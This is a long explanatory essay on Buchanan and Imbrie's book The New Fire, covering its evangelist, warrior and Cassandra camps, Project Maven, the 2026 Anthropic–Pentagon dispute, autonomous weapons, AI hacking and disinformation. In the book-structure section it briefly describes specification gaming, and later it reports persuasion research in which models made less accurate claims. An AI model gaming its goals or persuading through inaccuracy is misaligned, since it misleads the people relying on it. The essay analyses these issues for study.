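# The New Fire: Buchanan and Imbrie's evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

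## The book, its authors and the three camps

*The New Fire* is a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie about how artificial intelligence affects relations between states. MIT Press published it in March 2022, with the subtitle *War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI*, and issued a paperback two years later. Buchanan and Imbrie sort the people who argue over AI into three camps. Evangelists want the technology developed for the benefit of all humanity, above all through science. Warriors want it for national security as well as for science. Cassandras think AI is less useful and more dangerous than its promoters say. Buchanan and Imbrie follow these camps through disputes over weapons, hacking and disinformation, and conclude that democracies can compete with autocracies in AI without giving up their values.

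Buchanan and Imbrie wrote the book at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research institute that studies how new technologies affect national security. Buchanan ran its project on AI and cybersecurity and had already written two books on conflict between states in computer networks, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* and *The Hacker and the State*. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he recalled that he had come to see hacking as a cat-and-mouse game, interesting but limited in scope, while AI raised questions about intelligence itself. He dates his real conviction about AI to between 2018 and 2020, when researchers measured the scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow.

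Imbrie came from diplomacy and had worked on the political half of *The New Fire*'s subject before he began the book. The son of an American foreign service officer, he had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and then at the State Department, where he wrote speeches for Secretary of State John Kerry (CNAS, *Dr. Andrew Imbrie*). His first book, *Power on the Precipice* (2020), was about the choices facing the United States as a great power. In the CSET report *Agile Alliances*, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) examined how the United States and its allies could "deliver a democratic way of AI".

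By the time The New Fire appeared, both authors had joined the Biden administration, Buchanan in the White House science office and Imbrie at the State Department. They had finished writing it before joining, according to the author note that the bookseller Fishpond reprints. Its arguments are therefore views they held before they had much chance to act on them, not a defence of policies they had made.

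### Why fire and not electricity

People often compare AI with electricity to convey how important it will be. Buchanan and Imbrie object, as the reviewer for Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) explains, that this comparison assumes AI is already under control. Engineers have had a couple of centuries to understand electricity, and it now runs cheaply and safely in the background. Fire is a better comparison because it never became that safe and still burns houses down, though people have cooked with it for more or less as long as there have been people.

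Comparing AI to fire implies that its benefits and harms have the same source. Buchanan and Imbrie ask whether there could "ever be another force so productive and perilous", a line quoted in *The New Fire*, a post on the technology blog Reimagining the Future. Mind Matters' *If AI Is Like Fire, Let’s Not Get Left With Its Ashes* describes the risks as "equally a consequence of its power to help us". A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who wants to fix them and the intruder who wants to exploit them, and nobody can build it so that only the engineer benefits.

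Buchanan and Imbrie also hold that the outcome is open. John Ringquist, a US Army officer who reviewed the book for a military journal (Ringquist (2024), in *The New Fire*), found that they return repeatedly to the idea that technology "is not deterministic; it shapes and is shaped by human choices and society". This rules out the views that AI must end in catastrophe or must favour dictators. It also places responsibility on whoever makes the choices. Those choices cannot wait for ever, because AI, like fire, spreads. The authors' line about a productive and perilous force goes on to mention the exponential growth of AI's core components.

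In Bocconi University's *Humans Lead the 'AI Triad'*, an interview for the 2024 Italian edition, Imbrie called metaphors "imperfect devices" and offered the comparison with fire as a guide to the near and medium term only. The comparison is weaker when it comes to control. Anyone with a flint can start a fire, but the most capable AI systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which a government can therefore try to withhold. Electricity, with its power stations and grid, is arguably a closer match in this respect. Buchanan was himself insisting on the importance of those chips while he worked on the book.

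### The three sparks

Buchanan and Imbrie compare AI to fire and call data, algorithms and computing power (or "compute") its three sparks. Buchanan had set out the same three in a 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, where he summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

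The word "learn" matters most because in an older style of AI, programmers wrote human knowledge into the machine by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on what grandmasters had told its makers in advance. In machine learning, developers leave out such instructions and let the system find the patterns itself.

Buchanan and Imbrie introduce the sparks through machines that play games. The Chinese board game Go best shows the limits of the older style, in which people wrote a program's rules by hand. Go has so many possible lines of play that, on CSET's account, a program built this way could not have beaten a strong human. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, did it by learning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines that learn* reports that its developers fed 30 million Go moves into a neural network. Those moves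 were the data. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass signals to one another; training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. The network and the procedure for adjusting it were the algorithm. AlphaGo then played millions of games against itself and kept what worked, which took a great deal of arithmetic and therefore compute. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The research organisation CNA notes that most experts had thought such a win was still 15 to 20 years off.

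What happened next is at least as instructive. Within twenty months DeepMind had a successor, AlphaZero, that used no human games at all and needed only eight hours of play against itself. In other words, the sparks can partly stand in for one another: a better algorithm, given enough computing power, had made the 30 million human moves unnecessary. (This works neatly for Go, where the rules settle who has won. It is harder where no rule can score the result.)

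Buchanan's paper gives a second example, GPT-3, a text-writing system from 2020. To build it, engineers at the company OpenAI gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. Their algorithm had around 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and its task was to predict the next word. The engineers ran it on high-performance computers for days. Some of the resulting text struck 88 percent of readers as convincingly human.

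In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, Buchanan complained that policymakers had given the three sparks very unequal attention. People often compared data with oil, and they discussed algorithms too, but compute passed for "a boring commodity, unworthy of serious attention", partly because few people ever have reason to ask how fast their laptop is. China was doing well in data and algorithms, and Buchanan thought that if the United States and its partners had an advantage to press, it lay in compute, which he called a point of leverage between nations. Imbrie's emphasis was slightly different when he was asked about the triad in 2024. He mentioned the debate over whether more data and compute were bringing diminishing returns, then said that the people who design and deploy the systems underlie all three components.

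### How the book proceeds

The ten chapters fall into three parts, whose titles continue the fire metaphor. "Ignition" has a chapter on each spark, "Data", "Algorithm" and "Compute", and a fourth called "Failure". "Fuel" covers what people do with the technology, in "Inventing", "Killing", "Hacking" and "Lying". "Wildfire" contains "Fear" and "Hope". Each chapter is between 20 and 28 pages long, and about sixty pages of notes follow the last one. Ringquist calls the book part history, part technology primer and part policy treatise. An early reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* adds that Buchanan and Imbrie tell much of the technical story through the lives of the researchers.

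The table of contents partly reflects the authors' outlook. Three of the four chapters on uses are named after ways of doing harm. Even the fourth, "Inventing," is largely about the state, judging by Ringquist, who says it compares how Washington and Beijing get technology companies to serve them. "Failure" is in the first part, next to the sparks, because Buchanan and Imbrie treat AI's defects as part of the technology itself, which even a well-intentioned government would have to deal with.

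In *BOOK REVIEW*, written for the national security site the Cipher Brief, the cyber analyst James Voorhees identifies three such defects. The first is bias. Amazon tried out a hiring program that learned from the company's own data, and it recommended men overwhelmingly over women despite the company's efforts to prevent this. A system that learns from past decisions will pick up whatever preferences shaped them, and deleting the obvious label does not help much if other details in the record reveal the same information.

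Opacity, the second defect, means that people often cannot tell why a system produced the answer it did. Deep Blue's engineers could at least look up the chess knowledge they had put into it, but GPT-3 produces each word using 175 billion numbers that no person wrote, almost none of which means anything alone. This may be tolerable in a poem, but Voorhees points out that it undermines confidence where an error could be fatal.

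The third is specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally require but not what the person who gave them wanted. People leave much unsaid when they set a task because other people would understand it anyway. A machine has only the stated goal, and the better it is at pursuing that goal, the further it may stray from the unstated one. Voorhees gives the example of the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets to tell it when to stop, and floods the place.

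### Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

How much these failures matter is a large part of what separates the camps.

According to one NetGalley reader's summary, the evangelists hope for machines that can see, create and plan, and that help humanity reach its full potential. Imbrie gives medical diagnosis and drug discovery as examples. In the book's language, they want humanity to tend the new fire for the benefit of all. They fear it will be used for narrower ends. Voorhees reports that Buchanan and Imbrie find an anti-military bias among many evangelists, which became public when Google took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme.

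Warriors share the enthusiasm for science, but they also hope that AI will help to deter and win wars. Reimagining the Future repeats the historical parallel that nearly every military since the Byzantines has been ready to burn its enemies with some kind of flame. Warriors fear that a rival will use AI militarily first, above all China, which they expect to have fewer moral hesitations. So they want the armed forces to adopt AI and AI companies to cooperate.

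The Cassandras worry that AI systems will fail just when people most depend on them, and that what Imbrie calls a "mix of uncertainty and exuberance" will lead governments to rely on them anyway. They hope for restraint and want some decisions left to humans. A NetGalley reader gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm to be false. Buchanan and Imbrie seem to lean towards the Cassandras on nuclear weapons. Engadget presented its excerpt from their book, about a Soviet system, as showing why AI should stay out of nuclear brinkmanship.

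The three camps disagree about two separate questions, so they don't fall on a single line from optimism to pessimism. Evangelists and warriors mostly agree that AI works, or soon will, but disagree about whom it should serve. The Cassandras disagree with both about whether it works well enough to be trusted. A person can therefore easily belong to more than one camp, as Imbrie says in the Bocconi University interview. Someone can believe in AI for science and still see the risks, or care mainly about national security and still want money spent on testing. Imbrie considers all three viewpoints legitimate.

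Buchanan and Imbrie's third camp is named after Cassandra, the Trojan priestess of myth whose prophecies came true but whom nobody believed, and Troy suffered as a result. The name therefore leaves open the possibility that the camp is right, although it might sound dismissive because people commonly use it for anyone who keeps predicting disaster. Their definition of the camp combines a claim about AI's danger with a claim about its power, and a person can accept one without the other. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous because it will be extraordinarily capable agrees with the Cassandras about the danger but with the evangelists about the power, and so does not clearly fit any of the three camps.

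Not all reviewers describe the camps in the same way. One NetGalley reader calls the Cassandras pessimists, the evangelists optimists and the warriors realists, which favors the warriors and fits badly with Imbrie's even-handedness. Voorhees describes evangelists as people "who see no downside to AI if well-managed". The condition makes them less naive than they may sound, because it implies that AI has risks to manage. It is also very close to the publisher's pitch for the book, in Penguin's *The New Fire* (2024), that AI will become a force for good if we manage it well. On Voorhees's definition, then, Buchanan and Imbrie would have some claim to be evangelists themselves, and the real disagreement with the Cassandras would be over whether governments and companies can manage AI well.

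## Where the three camps divide: military AI, hacking and disinformation

### Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google's staff protested against in 2018, used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. The analysis fed into the choice of targets, as Fortune (2026) explains, and this made the work contentious. Software that identifies a vehicle in a video helps someone decide whether to fire at it, even though the software doesn't fire itself. Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the contract, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles in which, according to The Next Web, it pledged not to pursue weapons.

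An evangelist would say that the staff had kept a technology meant for everyone from becoming a tool of one country's military. A warrior would see some of the best AI engineers in the United States refusing to help defend the country. A Cassandra would worry no matter who wrote the software, because a program that mislabels a vehicle may get the people inside it killed, and an analyst with hours of footage to review may not notice the mistake.

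Buchanan and Imbrie compare Maven with civil-military fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology firms serve military needs. Ringquist writes that American companies opposed the Pentagon's project while Chinese ones had to comply. Voorhees adds that the Chinese Communist Party can compel any company to work with the state. But compelling a company to work does not guarantee good work. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he would love to know how far firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek really work with the Chinese military, and how much space they keep for themselves.

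The American half of the contrast has weakened too. When Google left Maven after the revolt, the data-analysis company Palantir took over the project, which according to Tom's Hardware has grown into a $13 billion programme. A government that cannot compel one company can often hire another, if the other is good enough.

Google came back to military work in spring 2026, when it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It reportedly covers "any lawful government purpose", but The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out that this comes from a single anonymous source. About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time management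 did not give way. The employees wrote, much as an evangelist would, that they wanted "to see AI benefit humanity".

### Anthropic and "all lawful use"

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, never shared the Google staff's objection to military work. It was the first developer of leading AI models to put one on the government's classified networks, where the armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Palantir's Maven software ran on Claude for a time. But Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

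In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), giving a different reason for each exclusion.

Amodei objected to domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up. If so, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection against it. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. He said they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems are not dependable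 enough to run them. He had offered to help the Pentagon improve those systems and said it had not accepted.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Its spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, said it would not let any company dictate terms for operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a part in such decisions and that its exclusions concerned broad areas of use. But Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei denied in his statement that the company had ever objected to a particular operation.

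When the deadline came, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government usually gives that label to firms from hostile countries, and it bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Valerie Wirtschafter, in Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026), said OpenAI's terms seemed fairly similar to what Anthropic had wanted, though others thought them much softer.

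Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she found the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and could not articulate a reason to expect sabotage. Her order permanently bars the administration from enforcing the measures at issue in her case, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

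The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the motive does not matter. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. They also disagreed with Lin, concluding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, took "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, because the law lists it alongside words like "sabotage". She thought the majority's reading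 would make the next supplier choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying in September that the Pentagon had already switched about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case.

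Amodei belongs to all three camps. Like a warrior, he opens his statement with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and he mentions that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He makes the Cassandras' argument about autonomous weapons. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is as hopeful as an evangelist's, suggesting that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten.

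The government also drew on more than one camp's thinking. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are so enormous and "opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Buchanan and Imbrie count opacity among AI's defects in their chapter on failure, and a Cassandra would conclude from it that armed forces should be slow to rely on AI at all. The Pentagon decided to drop one supplier and continue with others, whose models are presumably no easier to inspect. It could reply that the others had accepted its terms, but then its concern is whether it can trust the company, and the technology's opacity only makes that harder to determine.

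Nor did the warriors all take the Pentagon's side. Vincent, writing in October, describes a brief in which 17 former officials from both parties called the designation a pretext and warned that it threatened every defence contractor. One of them was Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser who had backed Buchanan's work on chip controls. (Buchanan does some advising for Anthropic, as he told ChinaTalk.)

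### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Voorhees describes the argument over these weapons as largely between Cassandras and warriors. The Cassandras say nobody can manage the risks. A machine may kill people by mistake, and even if it made no mistakes, there would still be the moral question of whether a machine should decide to kill at all.

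Warriors reply that armed forces can manage the risks, and that China, which they see as barely constrained by moral concerns, will gain an advantage if it builds these weapons and the United States does not. The second claim depends on the first, since an army gains little from a weapon that may attack its own side. China's willingness to build these weapons is therefore a strong reason for the United States to build them only if they are reliable.

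The reply also rests on the belief that autocratic regimes will have fewer qualms about machines that take human life. Ringquist says that Buchanan and Imbrie "assume" this, and the word seems fair, though the assumption is plausible. An autocrat has no free press to worry about and little to fear from a staff petition, and machines, unlike soldiers, will not refuse to fire on a crowd. Ringquist imagines riots in which an automated crowd-control system uses force without the judgement to apply it gradually. Yet a ruler who fears a coup also has a selfish reason to keep weapons under close personal control, which could restrain him as effectively as a moral scruple.

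The events of 2026 complicate the other half of the comparison. In the United States, the best-known restriction on autonomous weapons that year was a clause in a private company's contract, and the elected government was trying to remove it. This suggests that a democracy's qualms may lie more with its companies, courts and voters than with its defence ministry. It does not show that the Pentagon planned to build such weapons with Claude, since it asked for all lawful uses, not that one in particular. Google also left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that an ethics review had come first. The Next Web says Google is distinguishing between providing tools and building weapons, but doubts that the distinction means much on a classified network, where the military can use the tools for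 any lawful purpose.

Amodei's position falls between the two camps. He calls the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy, and he objects to fully autonomous ones only for now. So he accepts the warriors' view that the risks are manageable in principle and the Cassandras' view that nobody is managing them yet. The main remaining dispute is over who decides when the weapons are ready. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes that lawmakers settle part of this in the annual defence bill.

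### Hacking

Buchanan and Imbrie expected AI to help attackers at several stages of an intrusion. Voorhees lists finding weaknesses in software, automating attacks and deceiving defenders, as well as attacks on machine learning systems themselves. He calls the picture formidable but thinks it gives too much weight to offence, because more was already happening in defence than the book describes. He also thinks the Cassandras should argue that an automated attack can spread far beyond its target, as the NotPetya malware did when it brought down the systems of the shipping company Maersk.

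Buchanan told ChinaTalk how far automated hacking had advanced by late 2025. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs hacked one another. The programs could compete, but they did not yet use machine learning and were nowhere near as good as the best people. Buchanan pushed for a new contest while he was in the White House, and DARPA ran it in 2024 and 2025. He thought the results showed that machine learning could probably help find flaws. By then Google's Big Sleep system had also discovered significant "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

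Buchanan said that finding a software flaw is usually harder than exploiting it, and that the people who can find them are among the most valuable in any intelligence agency. Automating that step therefore matters more than automating the rest of an attack. AI was changing the other steps too, and Anthropic had reported that hackers it linked to China used AI to carry out key parts of an operation autonomously. Buchanan warned against hype and said there was "a long way to go", but the models of 2026 soon made that estimate look too cautious.

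Hacking fits the three camps badly because attackers and defenders want the same tool. A software company can run a flaw-finding program before release, leaving fewer flaws for intruders to exploit. Buchanan is "cautiously optimistic" that defenders will end up ahead, but he expects a substantial period of transition first, partly because so few organisations follow existing good practices. He shares the evangelists' hope, though his worry about the transition is closer to a Cassandra's. A warrior would add that the country with the best flaw-finder can also use it against its rivals' networks. That gives its spies a reason to keep some discoveries secret, even though the defenders' advantage depends on people sharing and fixing the flaws they find.

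### Disinformation

Before the book came out, Buchanan had studied machine-written propaganda with Lohn and other colleagues at CSET. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which they published in 2021, tested whether GPT-3 could do the work of professional disinformation writers. OpenAI had given the team access to the model before it was open to the public.

The team set GPT-3 six increasingly ambitious tasks. It was good at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It could also expand a headline into a story and rewrite a news article from a different point of view. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. When people chose and edited its output, it produced messages aimed at particular religious and racial groups within minutes.

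The last task was persuasion, which the team tested with a survey. Respondents read short messages written by GPT-3 about either the withdrawal from Afghanistan or American sanctions on China. The share of respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five messages against them, a large effect for so little text. But the team had selected the messages, so the result reflects human judgment as well as GPT-3's writing. The survey also could not show how people would react to such messages on social media, where replies, rival claims and other content compete for their attention.

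Later research has tested far better models on far more people. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaign that aimed only to persuade could therefore end up spreading falsehoods without asking a model to lie, which is much like the specification gaming that Buchanan and Imbrie describe.

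The warriors' usual argument does not apply to disinformation. A country can deter a rival that builds better missiles by building its own, but spreading propaganda abroad does nothing to protect its voters at home. Ringquist notes that China and Russia have been willing to exploit the openness of American democracy, and he values the book's chapters on deception for what they suggest about defence, including tools to detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images. Voorhees is less hopeful and says solutions are not obvious. Buchanan and his CSET colleagues had argued that machine-written text is too convincing to detect by its style, and had advised targeting the fake accounts that spread it. Better models have not made that advice obsolete, because it does not depend on the quality of the writing, but it helps less against a chatbot that people choose to talk to or a politician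 who posts under his own name.

### What the camps explain and what they miss

Buchanan and Imbrie defined their camps before most of these events, so applying them to the disputes of 2026 goes beyond the book. The camps still explain why the Google staff and the Pentagon could agree that the software worked yet want opposite things, and why better technology might win over some Cassandras but no evangelists. Amodei belongs to all three camps, but this is not a serious objection, since Imbrie himself says that people can belong to more than one.

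A more serious gap is that the three camps do not cover who should set limits on AI's use. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost entirely from private companies, and he called their relationship with the government the most fascinating question of the moment. A warrior who wants AI for national defence may think that the government should set every limit, or that the companies may set a few. The legal scholar Stephanie Pell, speaking on the Brookings podcast, thought that neither should settle these questions in a contract dispute and wanted Congress to do it.

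The camps also leave out more ordinary motives. Wirtschafter saw the Anthropic dispute largely as party politics, because the company had opposed the administration on state AI laws and people in the White House associated it with Biden. Competitors had a commercial interest in the outcome. Domestic surveillance, one of the two uses Amodei refused, sets citizens against their own government, whereas the warriors have in mind a conflict with China. Amodei and Hegseth ended up in court even though both are warriors by the book's definitions, since both want the American armed forces to have the best AI.

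## The argument that democracies can prevail, and its critics

Anthropic refused a demand from its own country's defence department and then sued. The main political question in *The New Fire* is whether a country that allows this can keep up with one that does not, and Buchanan and Imbrie think it can. They made their case in two paragraphs of *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*, a July 2022 Fast Company article, under the heading "Democracies can win in the age of AI". They began with the fear that democracies will lose.

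### What autocrats stand to gain

People who fear their government tend not to tell it what they think, so an autocrat has trouble knowing who is discontented. Finding out takes many police and informers, and AI could do much of that work cheaply. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, describes AI as a technology of prediction, which an autocrat can use to track individuals, predict who is likely to join unrest, and target rewards and punishments accordingly. A 2022 surveillance report from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, also describes algorithms that follow public sentiment online, according to a summary in Democracy Digest. A censor with such a tool needs fewer people to read what everyone writes.

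The technology's errors may matter less to an autocrat as well. Buchanan and Imbrie point out that American police have arrested innocent Black people solely because of a false facial recognition match. In a democracy, such arrests lead to lawsuits and bad press. A dictator can tolerate such mistakes, since people who believe the cameras recognise them will behave cautiously even if the cameras are often wrong.

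Autocrats can also compel companies to help them, as China does under civil-military fusion, and build weapons without ethical limits. Qi's *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back* adds that a government that ignores its citizens' rights can collect as much data as it likes. Democracies, by contrast, look "disjointed in their approach", according to the publisher's description of *The New Fire*.

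Buchanan took the opposing case seriously before he wrote the book. In CSET's *Tech Expert Ben Buchanan on the Links Between Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), he said one could argue that AI would help "solve some of the central problems of authoritarian regimes". The American Mind's *How America Can Get the Edge in AI* goes further, arguing that autocracies, China above all, will benefit disproportionately, and that legal and institutional constraints will keep the United States from deploying the models it invents on a large scale.

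### The reply

Buchanan and Imbrie call the fear "too fatalistic". They first object that technology does not determine politics by itself: "AI will shape statecraft, but so will statecraft shape AI." Qi quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who made a similar point when asked whether technological change was strengthening authoritarianism relative to democracy: "Only if we let that happen."

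This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the outcome is fixed, but it leaves the outcome open for autocrats too, so Buchanan and Imbrie also need a reason to expect democracies to do better. Their main one is that democracies have "an innovative ecosystem that can determine where the technology goes next". An advance reader on NetGalley cites two strengths that the book describes, control over the manufacture of computer chips and the ability to attract research talent. A researcher who can work anywhere has some reason to prefer a country where she can publish, criticise and change jobs freely.

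Open research is part of the same picture, and AlphaFold, which Buchanan and Imbrie praise in the article, is a good example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape matters a great deal for designing drugs. Working out a single one could take a doctoral student years. DeepMind began building AlphaFold in 2016 to predict the shape from the sequence, and by 2020, on Buchanan and Imbrie's account, it could solve the problem entirely. They expected the company to have published more than 130 million structures by the end of 2022, hundreds of times as many as people had found by hand. (A laboratory in Beijing can of course download them as easily as one in Boston. Openness speeds up the whole field, and it helps democracies in particular only if they are better at using the results.)

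Buchanan and Imbrie also think democracies can agree on norms for using AI at home and abroad that would guard against bias and protect civil liberties while letting people benefit from the technology. An autocracy can impose rules within its borders, but it has fewer close allies that might adopt them too.

Finally, they say that democracies can bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies in a way that "preserves and enhances democratic values". The article does not explain how, and this is its least developed part. Imbrie and Elsa Kania had given part of an answer in a passage that CSET quotes, which warned against casting aside "surety, security and reliability" in the rush to compete. If a careless army fields weapons that fail, testing has a military benefit as well as an ethical one.

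The article's medical examples could strengthen this point, though Buchanan and Imbrie use them for something else. A system built to find pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, because one hospital had sicker patients. Another, built to identify skin cancer, looked for a ruler in the photograph, since dermatologists often measure the lesions that worry them. In both cases someone noticed before the system went into use. People are more likely to notice and report such problems where doing so is safe, and a police chief who has told his superiors that a new system works may not want to hear that it has learned the wrong thing.

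### What the book recommends

One of the book's more specific concerns is technical standards, which fix what a product must do and how it must connect to other products. A company whose designs already match a standard can sell more easily around the world. Another NetGalley reader quotes Buchanan and Imbrie's complaint that Chinese companies and officials have pushed hard to write United Nations standards for facial recognition and surveillance systems. Buchanan and Imbrie say that failing to lead in this work "cedes vital ground to autocracies that will be hard to regain". They think democracies started slowly and want them to take part much more actively.

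Buchanan and Imbrie also recommend changes to education and immigration in the United States, Voorhees reports. These follow from the argument about talent, since a country can gain researchers by training them, admitting them, or preferably both. Ringquist finds in the book a belief that core values should help shape how developers write algorithms. Imbrie's work at CSET contains more detailed proposals for allies, such as coordinating how they screen foreign investment and raising awareness of how technology leaks abroad.

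Voorhees has doubts about this programme, saying that the United States has tried some of the changes to education and immigration before and that other recommendations are "simply not practical politically". He presents this as a minor reservation, but it may be more serious. The pessimists feared partly that democracies are too disjointed to act, and they would have a point if democracies' advantage depended on reforms that their legislatures could not pass. Voorhees avoids this conclusion because he thinks democracies are already ahead and the reforms would only add to their lead.

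### What reviewers made of it

Voorhees found much of the commentary on AI, democracy and China alarmist and welcomed the book as "a necessary corrective" that avoids easy optimism. He called its answers on autocracy and China even-handed. His main disagreement was that Buchanan and Imbrie give China too much credit. He argued that President Xi Jinping faces hurdles that could easily stop the country from becoming the innovator Xi commands it to be.

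Ringquist, writing in *Joint Force Quarterly*, worried more about the competition, observing that other countries are free to learn from either the American or the Chinese way of using AI and that many have not chosen the American one. He also thought that a democratic government might start from a security crisis and justify one use of autonomous systems after another until it reached results that nobody had intended. He thought the chapters on hacking, machine learning and deception might be the book's most useful, and he read the whole book as a warning to politicians and company heads that AI, like fire, can be destructive if they use it carelessly.

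Penguin quotes Andrew Robinson in *Nature* calling the book an "authoritative, coruscating analysis" of AI's present and future significance. Publishers choose favourable lines, so the quotation is little evidence of whether Robinson accepted the argument. Mind Matters considered Buchanan and Imbrie honest about AI's failures and approved of keeping a human in the loop. The NetGalley readers mostly liked the book, though one found the writing a bit dry and another thought the title was a cliché. One of these readers contrasted the book's optimism with historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that AI will favour autocracies.

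### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and his colleagues tested part of the argument, while reviewers could only judge whether it was plausible. Economists have long believed that autocracy and innovation fit together badly, because new technology threatens rulers and inventors fear that the state will take what they build. The team asked whether AI might be an exception, with repression and innovation reinforcing each other.

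They took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of worldwide news reports, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, and almost three million government contracts from the finance ministry's records. They matched these with the software that Chinese facial recognition companies had registered and with news of the companies' export deals.

Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Purchases rose only slightly just before an incident and much more in the following quarter, which suggests that the police were responding to it. Since places with more protest might differ in other ways, the economists also used the weather, which affects the likelihood of protest but is outside police control, and got similar results. Police in these places also bought more high-resolution cameras, and departments that had acquired more of the technology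 later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

It was harder to establish whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that cameras cause protest. The economists therefore looked at times when the weather favoured unrest. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures (the administrative level below the province) where police had already bought more AI than in those where they had bought less. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference. This evidence is indirect, and the team acknowledges that it "cannot directly estimate the effect". Heavily policed places may produce fewer news reports of protest as well as fewer protests.

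In the last part of the study, on innovation, Beraja and colleagues counted a contract as politically motivated if a public security agency signed it in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They compared each company's output before and after its first such contract. Two years later, companies were producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of this was for government, but commercial software also increased, and companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts with other government departments in the same prefectures had a smaller effect, so government connections alone do not explain the result. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer.

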